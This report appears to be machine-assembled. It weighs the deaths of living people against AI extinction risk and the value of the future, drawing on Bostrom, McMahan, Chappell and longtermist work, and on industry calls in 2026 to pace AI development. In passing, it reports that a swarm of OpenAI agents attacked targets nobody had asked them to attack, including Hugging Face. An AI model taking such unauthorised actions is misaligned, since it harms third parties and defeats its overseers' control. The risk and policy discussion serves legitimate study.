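# Harm to living people and the value of the future in the ethics of fast AI development

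## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

The debate over the ethics of fast AI development is about timing. Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that outperforms people at most kinds of intellectual work, and many researchers in the field think such systems might kill everyone alive. The same systems might also cure the diseases that kill people now, and perhaps slow or reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die each day of disease, ageing and other causes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs these deaths against the danger from AI to work out which launch date would be best for people who already exist. Faster development gives safety researchers less time, while slower development means more people die of things the technology might have cured.

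In this report, *living people* means the roughly eight billion people alive at the time of the decision. *Acceleration* means making advanced AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would, and *delay* means making it arrive later.

Almost everyone in the debate agrees that it would be terrible if AI killed all living people. They agree much less about why, and their reasons affect what they think could justify the risk. One account is that killing wrongs the victims because each person has a claim not to be killed, which the killer violates even if good comes of it. Another is that death is bad because the person who dies loses the years they would otherwise have had. Some philosophers put most of the weight on the value of the future, since the death of everyone would also prevent every later generation from existing.

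Many people would accept all of this to some degree, and in an ordinary murder there is no need to choose. In decisions about AI, the accounts can support different conclusions. The loss to the victims and the value of the future are separate considerations, though they are easily confused because both measure how good or bad an outcome is. A gamble that offers each living person a good chance of a much longer life can be excellent for them and dreadful for the future, because losing it would end human history. Conversely, a policy that makes extinction slightly less likely might lead to the deaths of hundreds of millions of living people and still leave the future better overall. A violation is not a quantity of good or bad, so a woman can object to someone killing her without claiming that the world would be worse without her.

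### Basic terms

*Consequentialism* is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are compared with those of the alternatives. *Deontology* covers views on which other things, such as duties and rights, also matter, so an act can be wrong even if it would have the best results. Few deontologists ignore results. Many also accept that the right not to be killed can be overridden when enough is at stake, though they disagree about how much is enough.

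A consequentialist still has to explain what makes an outcome good. *Impersonal value* is the goodness of an outcome as a whole, whoever exists in it, even if they would never have existed otherwise. Someone who cares about it can think a happy population is better than an empty world, even though an empty world has no one in it to be deprived. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. In the AI timing debate, that usually means someone now alive. Bostrom uses the term this way and leaves impersonal value for later work. The general view does not require this restriction, so it could also count a child who will exist in ten years whatever anyone decides about AI.

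The *total view* is a theory of impersonal value on which one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being. For example, ten billion people with a well-being score of 50 each have a total of 500 billion, while twenty billion people at 30 each have 600 billion. On the total view, the larger population is therefore the better outcome, although every person in it is worse off than anyone in the smaller one. When evaluating extinction, a believer in the total view counts the missing generations as well as the deaths. Since far more people could live later than are alive now, the missing generations usually make up most of the loss.

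*Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future matter most. Its axiological version concerns how good our options are, and its deontic version concerns what we ought to do. A person can accept the axiological claim and reject the deontic one, for instance by holding that killing some people to secure the far future would have the best results but still be wrong.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. A permanent worldwide tyranny could qualify even if it killed no one. Some advocates of acceleration doubt that human extinction would destroy most of the future's value if AI systems survived, because they expect those systems to build a civilisation of their own.

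Two consequentialists who agree on the definitions and the facts can still disagree about whether and when to launch an AI system if one counts only living people and the other counts everyone who might ever live.

### The ten-year case

Suppose that the developers of an advanced AI system can launch it now, with a 10% risk that it kills everyone, or after ten years of safety work, with a 5% risk. If the launch succeeds, ordinary deaths stop at once. Suppose also that only people alive today count, that each death counts equally, and that 170,000 of these people die each day until the launch. These figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not forecasts.

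Launching now would result in 800 million expected deaths, which is 10% of eight billion. If the launch is delayed, about 620 million people will die of ordinary causes over the decade. The remaining 7.4 billion will then face a 5% risk, which adds about 370 million expected deaths.

| | Launch now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deaths before the launch | none | 620 million |
| People from today's population alive at the launch | 8 billion | 7.38 billion |
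| Risk that the launch kills everyone | 10% | 5% |
| Expected deaths from the launch | 800 million | 370 million |
| Expected deaths in all | 800 million | 990 million |

Waiting therefore halves the risk of extinction but still leads to about 190 million more expected deaths among living people. With a ten-year wait, the risk would have to fall to about 2.4% for the two options to have equal expected deaths. If safety researchers could halve the risk in six years, however, waiting for them would save lives. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that success abolishes ordinary death, which is very generous to an early launch. If AI medicine prevented only half of ordinary deaths, waiting would lead to fewer expected deaths by the end of the decade, 990 million against about 1.08 billion for launching now.

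Expected deaths are averages over possible outcomes. Launching now results in 800 million expected deaths, but it would actually kill either nobody (a 90% chance) or everybody (a 10% chance). Waiting makes 620 million deaths certain and adds a 5% chance that everyone else dies too. A person who thinks the death of all humanity is worse than eight billion separate deaths has a reason to wait that the totals in the table leave out.

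Counting future people also reverses the ranking, even if there are only half as many of them as there are people alive today. Suppose that humanity, if it survived, would go on to include another four billion people. Waiting lowers the risk of extinction by five percentage points, which adds 200 million future lives in expectation (5% of four billion). For someone who considers a life that never begins at least as great a loss as a death, this outweighs the 190 million extra deaths from waiting. Longtermists usually consider far larger futures. One of the main points in dispute is whether a life that never begins is a loss of this kind.

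The example also counts a death from heart disease and a death caused by an AI system as the same, although nobody inflicts the heart disease, while identifiable people would have built the system and switched it on. If killing is worse than failing to save, counting deaths leaves out a moral difference. Nobody in the example has agreed to the gamble, either. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, but a patient can refuse surgery. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes the lack of consent one of his main complaints. He objects that Bostrom never mentions it, and thinks developers should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

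### How large the risk might be

The 10% in the example is close to the figure a typical AI researcher gives. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed the field since 2016 and published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 10%, and that the mean was 18.3%. In the pooled answers to three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% at least 25%. A year earlier the median had been 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so most of the change was among the less worried half of respondents.

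AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues to take its survey, and only about one in ten replied. Its researchers think staff at frontier companies, which build the most capable models, are probably under-represented. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment. This matters a great deal if the concern is the deaths of living people, because people who have permanently lost control of their future may still be alive. The results also depend heavily on who answers. When the organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk put a similar question to their own audience, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%.

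Some individuals inside the companies give higher estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported in September that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. He was responding to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). A note in Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the chance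 at about 50%, with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These two estimates are not directly comparable because their time frames and conditions differ, and people who volunteer such figures in public are not a representative sample of their profession.

An earlier forecasting tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute produced a lower figure, near 3%, for the chance of extinction from AI this century, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, which reports on a newer study from MIT. The 272 experts in the MIT study judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, but a catastrophe could mean a loss of 100 billion dollars with no deaths, or a million deaths, about as many as ordinary causes produce in six days.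 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). His view seems about right. The surveys make a risk of several per cent or more hard to dismiss, but they cannot show whether ten years of safety work would halve it.

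### Calls to slow down, and the replies

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government, in a signed statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wanted the ability to slow down but left open whether anyone should use it yet. They also disagreed among themselves. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to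 Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further and called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He takes the harm of delay seriously, because he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Two developments changed his mind about speed. AI had begun to accelerate the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed him.

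Governments were less receptive. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Both replies are about who would gain from a slowdown, not the size of the risk to living people. That bears more on whether a slowdown could happen than on whether it should.

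In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) adds detail but still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes careful developers can build it safely. He also objects to picturing AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since the odds depend on what developers and governments do. The objection is fair, and it applies to the ten-year case, where the 10% and the 5% depend only on the date. In reality, risk could fall a lot or not at all over those ten years, depending on how people used them.

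Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his main proposals. One is a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help develop its successors, with an exception for safety work. Another would let regulators block models that passed set levels of capability without matching gains in safety. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

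Critics who want more caution found this inadequate. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. According to the same article, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one by one could mean endorsing dangerous work. Researchers may also be moving towards more caution. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half of those who answered a recent survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development.

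The delays under discussion are much shorter than ten years, so a smaller reduction in risk would offset the deaths they cause. At 170,000 deaths a day, a 90-day delay would lead to about 15 million deaths on the assumptions of the ten-year case, and a fall in risk from 10% to 9.8% would offset them. A two-year delay would lead to about 124 million deaths, and the risk would have to fall to roughly 8.6%. Someone who cares only about people now alive could therefore support the slowdown that Amodei describes and reject a ten-year wait, provided the slowdown reduced the risk by that much. A 90-day limit on how companies use a new model may delay advanced AI by much less than 90 days.

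Häggström (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Until there are binding rules, Anthropic has promised to wait only 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Assuming that six more generations of models remain before the company loses control, Häggström calculates that the promise would postpone disaster by at most 84 days. Amodei would accept longer waits if competitors had to accept them too. Häggström's deeper objection, which does not depend on the number of days, is that anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay or avoid it, whatever others do.

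## What makes killing a person wrong

Philosophers who ask why killing is wrong usually argue about single killings, because a mass killing is bad in so many ways that it is hard to tell which of them matter.

Suppose a 40-year-old hermit enjoys his life and would have lived another 40 years, but one night a stranger kills him painlessly in his sleep. Nobody misses him or ever finds out. Now suppose the stranger also creates a new person, who would otherwise never have existed and whose whole life will contain exactly as much well-being as the hermit's remaining years would have. This second version is the *replacement case*.

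The hermit's death rules out some familiar explanations even without the new person. One is that killing is wrong because it brutalises the killer. In *Why Abortion is Immoral*, the philosopher Don Marquis (1989) replies that killing brutalises people only because they get used to doing something terrible, so the terribleness needs a separate explanation. The grief of friends and relatives can't be the main reason either, since a hermit may have neither.

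### What the victim loses

Marquis argues that killing is wrong mainly because of what it does to the victim. The hermit loses all the experiences, activities and enjoyments of the rest of his life, including those he would only later have come to value. He loses them even though he felt nothing and nobody noticed. Marquis does not claim that only this loss can make killing wrong, but he thinks it is enough to create a very strong presumption against killing. The same reasoning would count against killing intelligent aliens with futures like ours, but not always against killing someone who faces only pain and wants to die.

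He developed the account to argue against abortion, on the ground that a fetus also has a valuable future. Many philosophers who reject that conclusion still accept the view of death behind it, the *deprivation account*. On this view, death is bad for a person to the extent that it deprives them of a life that would have been good. In its simplest form, the badness of a death is the value of the longer life the person would have had, minus the value of the life they actually had. Jeff McMahan, in *Death, Killing, and War*, points out that this makes death right after conception the worst death, assuming that people begin to exist at conception. About two-thirds of human embryos die naturally before birth, and hardly anyone regards this as a catastrophe.

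His alternative is the *time-relative interest account*. On this account, how bad a death is for someone depends on how much good life they would have had and how closely their mind at death is connected with the mind that would have lived it. Memories, beliefs, intentions and character all contribute to the connection. A fetus has almost none of these, so its loss counts for much less than the number of years would suggest. The hermit has a settled character and 40 years of memories, so his loss needs little discounting.

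According to McMahan, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer holds that death is bad for someone only if it frustrates one of their desires. The hermit wants to go on living and perhaps to repair his roof in the spring. By killing him, the stranger frustrates those desires, even though the hermit never learns of it.

Marquis objects that it is also seriously wrong to kill people who are asleep, tired of life, or suicidal. Sleep is a weak counterexample, since a man does not stop wanting to see his daughter when he falls asleep. The suicidal teenager is a better one, because she may have no present wish to live and yet have a great deal to lose. Marquis also argues that people want to live because life contains good things, so those good things must be more fundamental than the desire. Otherwise someone could take the badness out of an early death by changing the victim's desires. The desire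 view also makes death a trivial harm to infants, who cannot want to go on living because they have no idea of themselves as beings with a future. These objections are strong against the claim that only desires matter, but desires could still matter somewhat. McMahan's own account of death's badness gives less weight to future goods that a person has little desire for.

### Years lost and the equality of victims

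If killing is wrong because of what the victim loses, it should be more wrong when the victim loses more. McMahan (1995), in *Killing and Equality*, tests this with the example of a massacre in which one soldier shoots a 20-year-old and another shoots a 90-year-old who had only months to live. If the young man would have lived 60 more years and the old man six months, the first soldier has taken 120 times as much life as the second. Yet most people think the two murders are equally wrong. They also think two murders are equally wrong when one victim is cheerful and the other depressive, or one is rich and the other poor, even if the cheerful or rich victim had a much better life ahead.

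*The Ethics of Killing* (McMahan, 2002) calls the view that killing one person is as wrong as killing any other, if the killings are otherwise alike, the Equal Wrongness Thesis. Persons here are beings with capacities such as self-consciousness and reasoning. The number of victims, their consent and the killer's relationship to them can still make one act worse than another.

People may be judging the soldiers, who seem equally vicious, rather than what each soldier did. To test this, McMahan changes the story so that the young man's killer enjoys it while the old man's killer is reluctant, and he still finds the two acts equally wrong. The acts might also seem equally wrong because both crimes are so enormous that the difference between them gets lost. But if wrongness depended on the years lost, killing the old man would hardly be a serious crime.

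A rescuer who could prevent only one of the murders should presumably save the 20-year-old. McMahan agrees, but says this is because the 20-year-old has more at stake, not because his murder would be a greater wrong. The years at stake can matter in the same way when killing is permissible. In one of McMahan's cases, a runaway trolley will kill hundreds of people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track with a young person or a track with an old one. If the bystander may divert it, the two people's ages are relevant to which track to choose. Someone who believes that all murders are equally wrong could therefore still object that the ten-year case counts every death the same, even though a 20-year-old has more to lose than a 90-year-old.

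Life extension would make the deprivation account's results more extreme. Suppose AI medicine gave people another thousand healthy years. Killing the hermit would deprive him of 1,000 years instead of 40, which on the simplest version makes it 25 times as wrong. Killing an old person would be nearly as wrong as killing a young one, since both would have about a thousand years to lose. But if a woman could afford the treatment and her neighbour, with 40 years left, could not, killing her would be 25 times as wrong as killing him. This is the old problem about rich and poor victims on a much larger scale, and it gives egalitarians a good reason to reject years lost as the measure of how wrong a killing is.

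The time-relative interest account reduces the gap, because a person's connection with their distant future might be weak. Suppose, for illustration, that the connection halves every 50 years. A thousand good years would then count for about as much as 72 fully connected years, and 40 good years for about 31. Killing someone with a thousand years ahead would be a little over twice as bad as killing someone with 40, rather than 25 times as bad. McMahan thinks the connection varies little between persons with ordinary lives. Nobody has lived for centuries, so there is no evidence of how quickly it would fade.

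The size of the loss also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If an AI system kills the hermit, he loses 40 years if the alternative was a world without advanced AI, but he might lose a thousand if it was a slower, safer launch within his lifetime. On the deprivation account, a disaster caused by haste can be far worse for its victims than the same disaster would be if safe AI had been impossible.

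To explain why killing one person is as wrong as killing another, McMahan separates the value of a person's life from the worth of the person. The value of a life depends on what it contains, which varies a great deal. Worth depends on what kind of being the person is, and killing someone fails to respect that worth. But the capacities that seem to give people their worth, such as reasoning and imagination, also vary from person to person. McMahan therefore proposes a threshold. Everyone above it has equal worth and an equal claim to respect, while below it the wrongness of killing depends mainly on the harm, as with most animals. This gives egalitarians the result they want, but it remains unclear why differences in capacity should stop mattering at exactly that point.

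In *Not All Killings Are Equally Wrong*, Karhu argues that killing a woman one month before she would have died is no worse than knocking her unconscious for that month, which is no worse than knocking her unconscious for a month in the middle of her life. If all killings were equally wrong, then killing someone with 50 good years ahead would also be no worse than knocking someone unconscious for a month, which is absurd. *Killing, wrongness, and equality*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, also defends the view that the permissibility of killing depends on age.

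The argument works only if ending a person for good is not especially bad. Frances Kamm, whose work Karhu discusses, thinks it is, because the killer decides, against another person's will, that she will no longer exist. Karhu replies with the case of a driver who presses a button that splits a pedestrian, like an amoeba, into two people. The original pedestrian has arguably ceased to exist, but this seems nothing like running her over. The example shows that Kamm's idea needs refining, but a defender can say that the pedestrian keeps almost everything that matters in survival because two people carry on her mental life, while nobody carries on the hermit's. It seems most plausible that every killing of a person involves a serious wrong that does not depend on age, and that taking many good years can make the killing worse.

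### What one person owes another

Many philosophers describe the wrong in terms of rights. If the hermit has a right not to be killed, the stranger owes a duty to the hermit in particular. Kiesewetter (2023), in *Pro Tanto Rights and the Duty to Save the Greater Number*, explains such duties with the example of a promise. Alan promises Belma that he will help her move house. If he fails to turn up, he owes her an apology and perhaps compensation. He cannot excuse himself by saying that there was a good play on that evening, or even that a second, equally good play followed it. Only Belma can release him from the promise. Her neighbour Daria also has a reason to help, because it would make Belma's day easier, but Daria owes her nothing because she has made no promise.

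Kiesewetter thinks that the duty not to harm people has most of the same features, though the person it is owed to may not be able to waive it completely. It normally excludes ordinary reasons to benefit others from consideration, so the stranger cannot justify killing the hermit on the grounds that one or even two other people would enjoy living in his hut.

Robert Nozick treated rights as *side constraints*, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of reducing rights violations. Kamm defends a related idea, *inviolability*, a moral status that makes it wrong to treat people in certain ways for the sake of a greater good. Neither idea requires that rights hold whatever the stakes. Kiesewetter argues that stronger considerations can override a right, as when a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks a window to shelter in a locked cabin and survive. The owner still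 has a right to the cabin, and the hiker should pay for the window.

Wronging someone is different from making the world worse. If Alan promises his friend Carlos that he will help Belma, he owes it to Carlos to help her, even though Belma gets the benefit. A woman who dies of an untreatable illness has suffered a great loss, but nobody has wronged her.

A death can also be bad for the person who dies without making the world worse. McMahan takes an example from John Broome, who distinguishes the level at which a life is worth living from the level at which it adds value to the world. Suppose a life is worth living if it scores above 0, but improves the world only if it scores above 10. A woman whose remaining life would score 5 would lose something by dying, but the world would be no worse without those years. She would still have a complaint against anyone who killed her, and a theory concerned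 only with how good the world is could not account for that complaint.

### Replacing one person with another

Classical utilitarians judge actions by the total happiness that results. They count a death as the loss of the happiness the person would have had, plus the effects on everyone else. If each of the hermit's 40 remaining years scores 1, killing him removes 40 units of happiness, which is enough to make the secret killing wrong. In the replacement case, the new person's life adds 40 units, so the total does not change. Since there are also no grieving relatives or frightened neighbours, a classical utilitarian has no objection left, and would count the killing as an improvement if the new life scored 41.

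| What makes killing wrong | Killing the hermit | Killing him and creating an equally happy person |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a valuable future | Wrong, because he loses 40 good years | Still wrong, because he does not get them back |
| Thwarted preferences | Wrong, because he wants to live | Wrong unless the new person's satisfied preferences make up for his |
| Failure to respect a person's worth | Wrong | Equally wrong |
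| Violation of a right | Wrong | Equally wrong |
| Lower total happiness | Wrong, because the total falls by 40 | Wrong only through side effects, and here there are none |

In real life, side effects would nearly always make such a killing wrong. Murderers get caught, people fear them, and nobody can create a replacement who is guaranteed to be happy. A utilitarian therefore has excellent reasons to support strict laws against murder. But these reasons are about what might happen to other people, whereas the obvious objection to killing the hermit is about the hermit. Some advocates of acceleration apply similar reasoning to humanity as a whole.

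Marquis can reject the replacement because he denies that anyone has a duty to produce as many valuable futures as possible. He makes this point to explain why his argument against abortion does not also condemn contraception: before conception, there is nobody who could lose a future. By the same reasoning, if the stranger had never created the new person, he would have deprived nobody of anything, and creating them does nothing to compensate the hermit. But the deprivation account alone does not justify rejecting the replacement. Someone who thinks death is bad because of the lost years, and that good years in a new life can cancel a loss in an old one, will agree with the utilitarian.

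Singer argued in *Practical Ethics* that animals with no sense of their own future might be replaceable, but that people who want to go on living are not. This requires that the new person's satisfied preferences not make up for the hermit's frustrated ones. One way to get that result is to treat preferences like debts. Frustrating a preference leaves a debt unpaid, while creating and satisfying one only brings the account back to zero. But almost everyone dies with some preferences unsatisfied, so on this view even the birth of a very happy child makes the world slightly worse. If satisfied preferences count as gains instead, the hermit becomes replaceable again.

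### Are people containers of value?

The replacement case supports a long-standing complaint about utilitarianism. John Rawls wrote that it "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". In Singer's comparison, the beings in the theory are like receptacles of something valuable, and it does not matter if one breaks so long as its contents go into another without spilling. Richard Yetter Chappell defends utilitarianism in *Value Receptacles*. He thinks the complaint applies only to crude versions of the theory.

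One crude version of utilitarianism treats happiness as good in itself and people as only the places where it occurs. Someone who believed this would relieve Bob's agony to reduce the total agony in the universe, and helping Bob would be incidental. Chappell agrees that this is perverse, but says that utilitarians can care about relieving his agony because it is bad for him. If they became convinced that some pain was good for Bob in itself, they would no longer want to remove it for its own sake.

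One could still treat people as interchangeable. Chappell imagines Connie, who has enough antidote to save only one of two poison victims. She sees that total well-being will be the same whichever she saves, and she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. According to Chappell, her mistake is to value only the total, and each victim as a means to it, when she should value each person's well-being separately. She would then be torn between two equally strong reasons. Whichever victim she saved, she would regret the other's death for that person's sake, whereas an investor who spends five dollars to make ten has nothing comparable to regret.

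Seth Lazar objects that Connie's original attitude is a straw man. He argues, as quoted by Chappell (2018) in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, that total well-being just is the well-being of all the individuals taken together, so nobody could value the total for its own sake and the individuals only as means. But Chappell points out in *Value Receptacles* that a person can want a pleasant massage without caring which foot gets it. The pleasure in either foot is part of what they want, and they are happy to exchange one for the other. Connie's attitude to the two victims is similar, so it is a possible attitude, and Chappell is right that utilitarians do not have to share it.

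However, valuing people separately does not change the verdict on the replacement case. The hermit still loses 40 units and the new person still gains 40. A utilitarian who follows Chappell can mourn the hermit as an individual, but has no more reason than before to think that the stranger acted wrongly. If the new person gained 41, the killing would still be right on this view, although regrettable. A commenter on Chappell's blog post *Equal vs Identical Value* (2009) made much the same point, that people may be replaceable without being mere receptacles, and Chappell agreed.

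Elsewhere in *Value Receptacles*, Chappell suggests that utilitarians could count a death as bad partly because it thwarts the person's plans and projects, in addition to preventing future happiness. If this adds 10 units to the badness of killing the hermit, the total is 50, and the verdict changes because a new life worth 40 no longer makes up for his death, though one worth 51 would. The added protection also depends on having projects, so it may be close to zero if the hermit enjoys each day with no plans for the next. Rights and respect, by contrast, protect him just as much as they protect a man halfway through writing a novel.

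Chappell leaves open whether utilitarians should go further and prefer benefits to actual people over the creation of happier new ones. He accepts that the two sides of the choice differ in kind. The stranger can spare the hermit for the hermit's own sake but cannot create the new person for that person's sake, because that person does not exist yet. Any reason to create them has to be impersonal. People who hold a person-affecting view think this difference is enough to make the replacement wrong, whereas on the total view it does not affect how the 40 units on each side compare.

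## How much the lives of future people count

If a new happy life can make up for one that ends, then the people who might live after us matter to the timing of AI as much as the people alive now, and there could be far more of them. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many and considers whether their numbers are a reason to hurry or to be careful.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. If an advanced civilisation could support ten billion people around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at one time. If each person lives for a century, or about three billion seconds, every second of delay in settling those stars loses more than ten trillion lives.

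His figure for simulated minds is much higher. He assumes that a star could power 10⁴² calculations a second and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷, which allows 10²⁵ simulated people per star and 10³⁸ in the supercluster. The lower figure does not depend on computers being conscious, and it is large enough for his argument.

By these numbers, bringing the settlement of space forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity, but reducing the risk of extinction matters far more. Extinction would lose all of those lives, whereas a delay would lose only a small fraction of them, because galaxies last for billions of years and people alive today could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. Bostrom concludes that, for a utilitarian, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million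 years.

A simple calculation gives a figure of this size. Suppose the stars remain usable for a billion years and a settled supercluster produces the same value each year. Ten million years is 1% of that time, so losing it is about as bad as a 1% chance of losing everything. In the ten-year case, waiting raises the chance of survival from 90% to 95%. On these assumptions, that improvement would justify a wait of up to about 53 million years, because a 95% chance of the remaining 947 million years is worth about the same as a 90% chance of the full billion.

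Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) makes a similar argument that counts only future lives on Earth. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there could be 10¹⁶ more human lives of about a century each. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or one in a hundred million, would therefore save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom suggests a rule of thumb called *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He offers it only as a guide for acting on impersonal concern for humanity and accepts that there are other moral aims.

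Bostrom also quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With today's population, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people, and killing everyone would add 80 million deaths. Going by deaths alone, nearly all the harm comes from killing the first 99%. Parfit thought that killing the last 1% would make a much greater difference than killing the first 99%, because only that would end a history that might otherwise continue for a billion years.

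### Future lives in the ten-year case

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) turned this line of thought into a general thesis about value. According to *axiological strong longtermism*, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future here means everything after, say, the next 100 years. Their main estimate of the expected number of future beings is 10²⁴. They also try 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴, the lower of which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and that there are no digital minds.

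Greaves and MacAskill test their thesis against mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They estimate that spending a billion dollars on AI safety and policy would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points. Even if there are only 10¹⁴ future lives, each $100 would then do as much good as saving 100 lives. But they concede that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figures. On the same low estimate of future lives, further asteroid detection and pandemic preparation both do less good per dollar than nets, so their conclusion would depend heavily on an educated guess about AI.

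Now suppose that humanity would go on to include another 10²³ people if it survived the launch in the ten-year case. Waiting raises the chance of survival by five percentage points, which adds 5 × 10²¹ expected lives. It also leads to 190 million extra expected deaths among living people, which favoured launching now, but it gains 26 trillion expected future lives for each of those deaths. Even with only 10¹⁴ future lives, waiting would gain 26,000 for each extra death. The delay would also mean losing some future lives, but comparatively few. If the 10²³ lives were spread evenly over a billion years, losing ten years would mean about 10¹⁵ fewer lives, a five-millionth of the gain.

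Waiting also makes it less likely that AI kills the people alive now, but on the total view their survival matters this much because without them there would be no future generations. Suppose a government could lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion, but only by taking food and medicine from seven billion people, all of whom would die, to stock shelters for the rest. One billionth of 10²³ future lives is 10¹⁴, about 14,000 times the number of people who would die. If there were no other effects, the total view would favour taking the food and medicine.

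*The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas, 2019) gives a similar example with 10²⁰ future lives. If maximising expected well-being is all that matters, replacing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction with the same chance of that future would justify destroying the well-being of everyone alive ten times over. A utilitarian can reply that governments willing to starve people for a distant benefit are likely to be mistaken about the benefit. That is a good reason to distrust such governments, but the people who starve would object more directly to the harm done to them.

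### When progress should come sooner

*Astronomical Waste* argues that delay loses value because the stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. If something other than the stars burning out ends humanity, reaching them sooner may gain nothing. The philosopher Toby Ord has worked out when it does gain something. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve and measures the value of the whole future by the area under it. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research group Forethought, he uses such curves to examine what would happen if every kind of progress came one year earlier.

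For example, suppose this year scores 50, next year 51, and so on for 50 years, up to 99 in the last year. Moving progress ahead by a year means skipping the year that scores 50. If humanity ends on a fixed date, perhaps because of an asteroid, people gain a final year that scores 100, so the total rises by 50. If humanity ends because of something it invents, the end also comes a year sooner, so nothing replaces the skipped year and the total falls by 50.

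Ord argues that the long record of rising living standards cannot settle whether progress is good overall, because it does not show whether progress also brings the end of humanity closer. He does not claim that progress is bad, and he leaves open which kind of ending is more likely. His argument weakens a common case for acceleration. If AI might be the invention that ends humanity, the benefits of earlier inventions are poor evidence that speeding up AI is good for the future as a whole. Faster progress may still be good for people alive now. Someone with 40 years left to live gains from it even if it moves the end of humanity from the year 3000 to 2999.

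Faster AI development also differs from moving everything ahead by a year, because safety research and political institutions may not keep up. Ord uses the term *differential progress* for advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. This could mean speeding up AI safety work while slowing other AI work.

### The procreation asymmetry

The calculation with 10²³ lives counts a life that never begins as a loss. Many people reject this because they accept the *procreation asymmetry*. According to this principle, when the choice is between creating some people and creating nobody, and nobody else is affected, it is wrong to create people who would certainly have bad lives, but permissible and not required to create people who would certainly have good ones. For example, a couple who know that any child of theirs would live in constant agony ought not to conceive one, but a couple who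 could have a happy child do nothing wrong by choosing not to.

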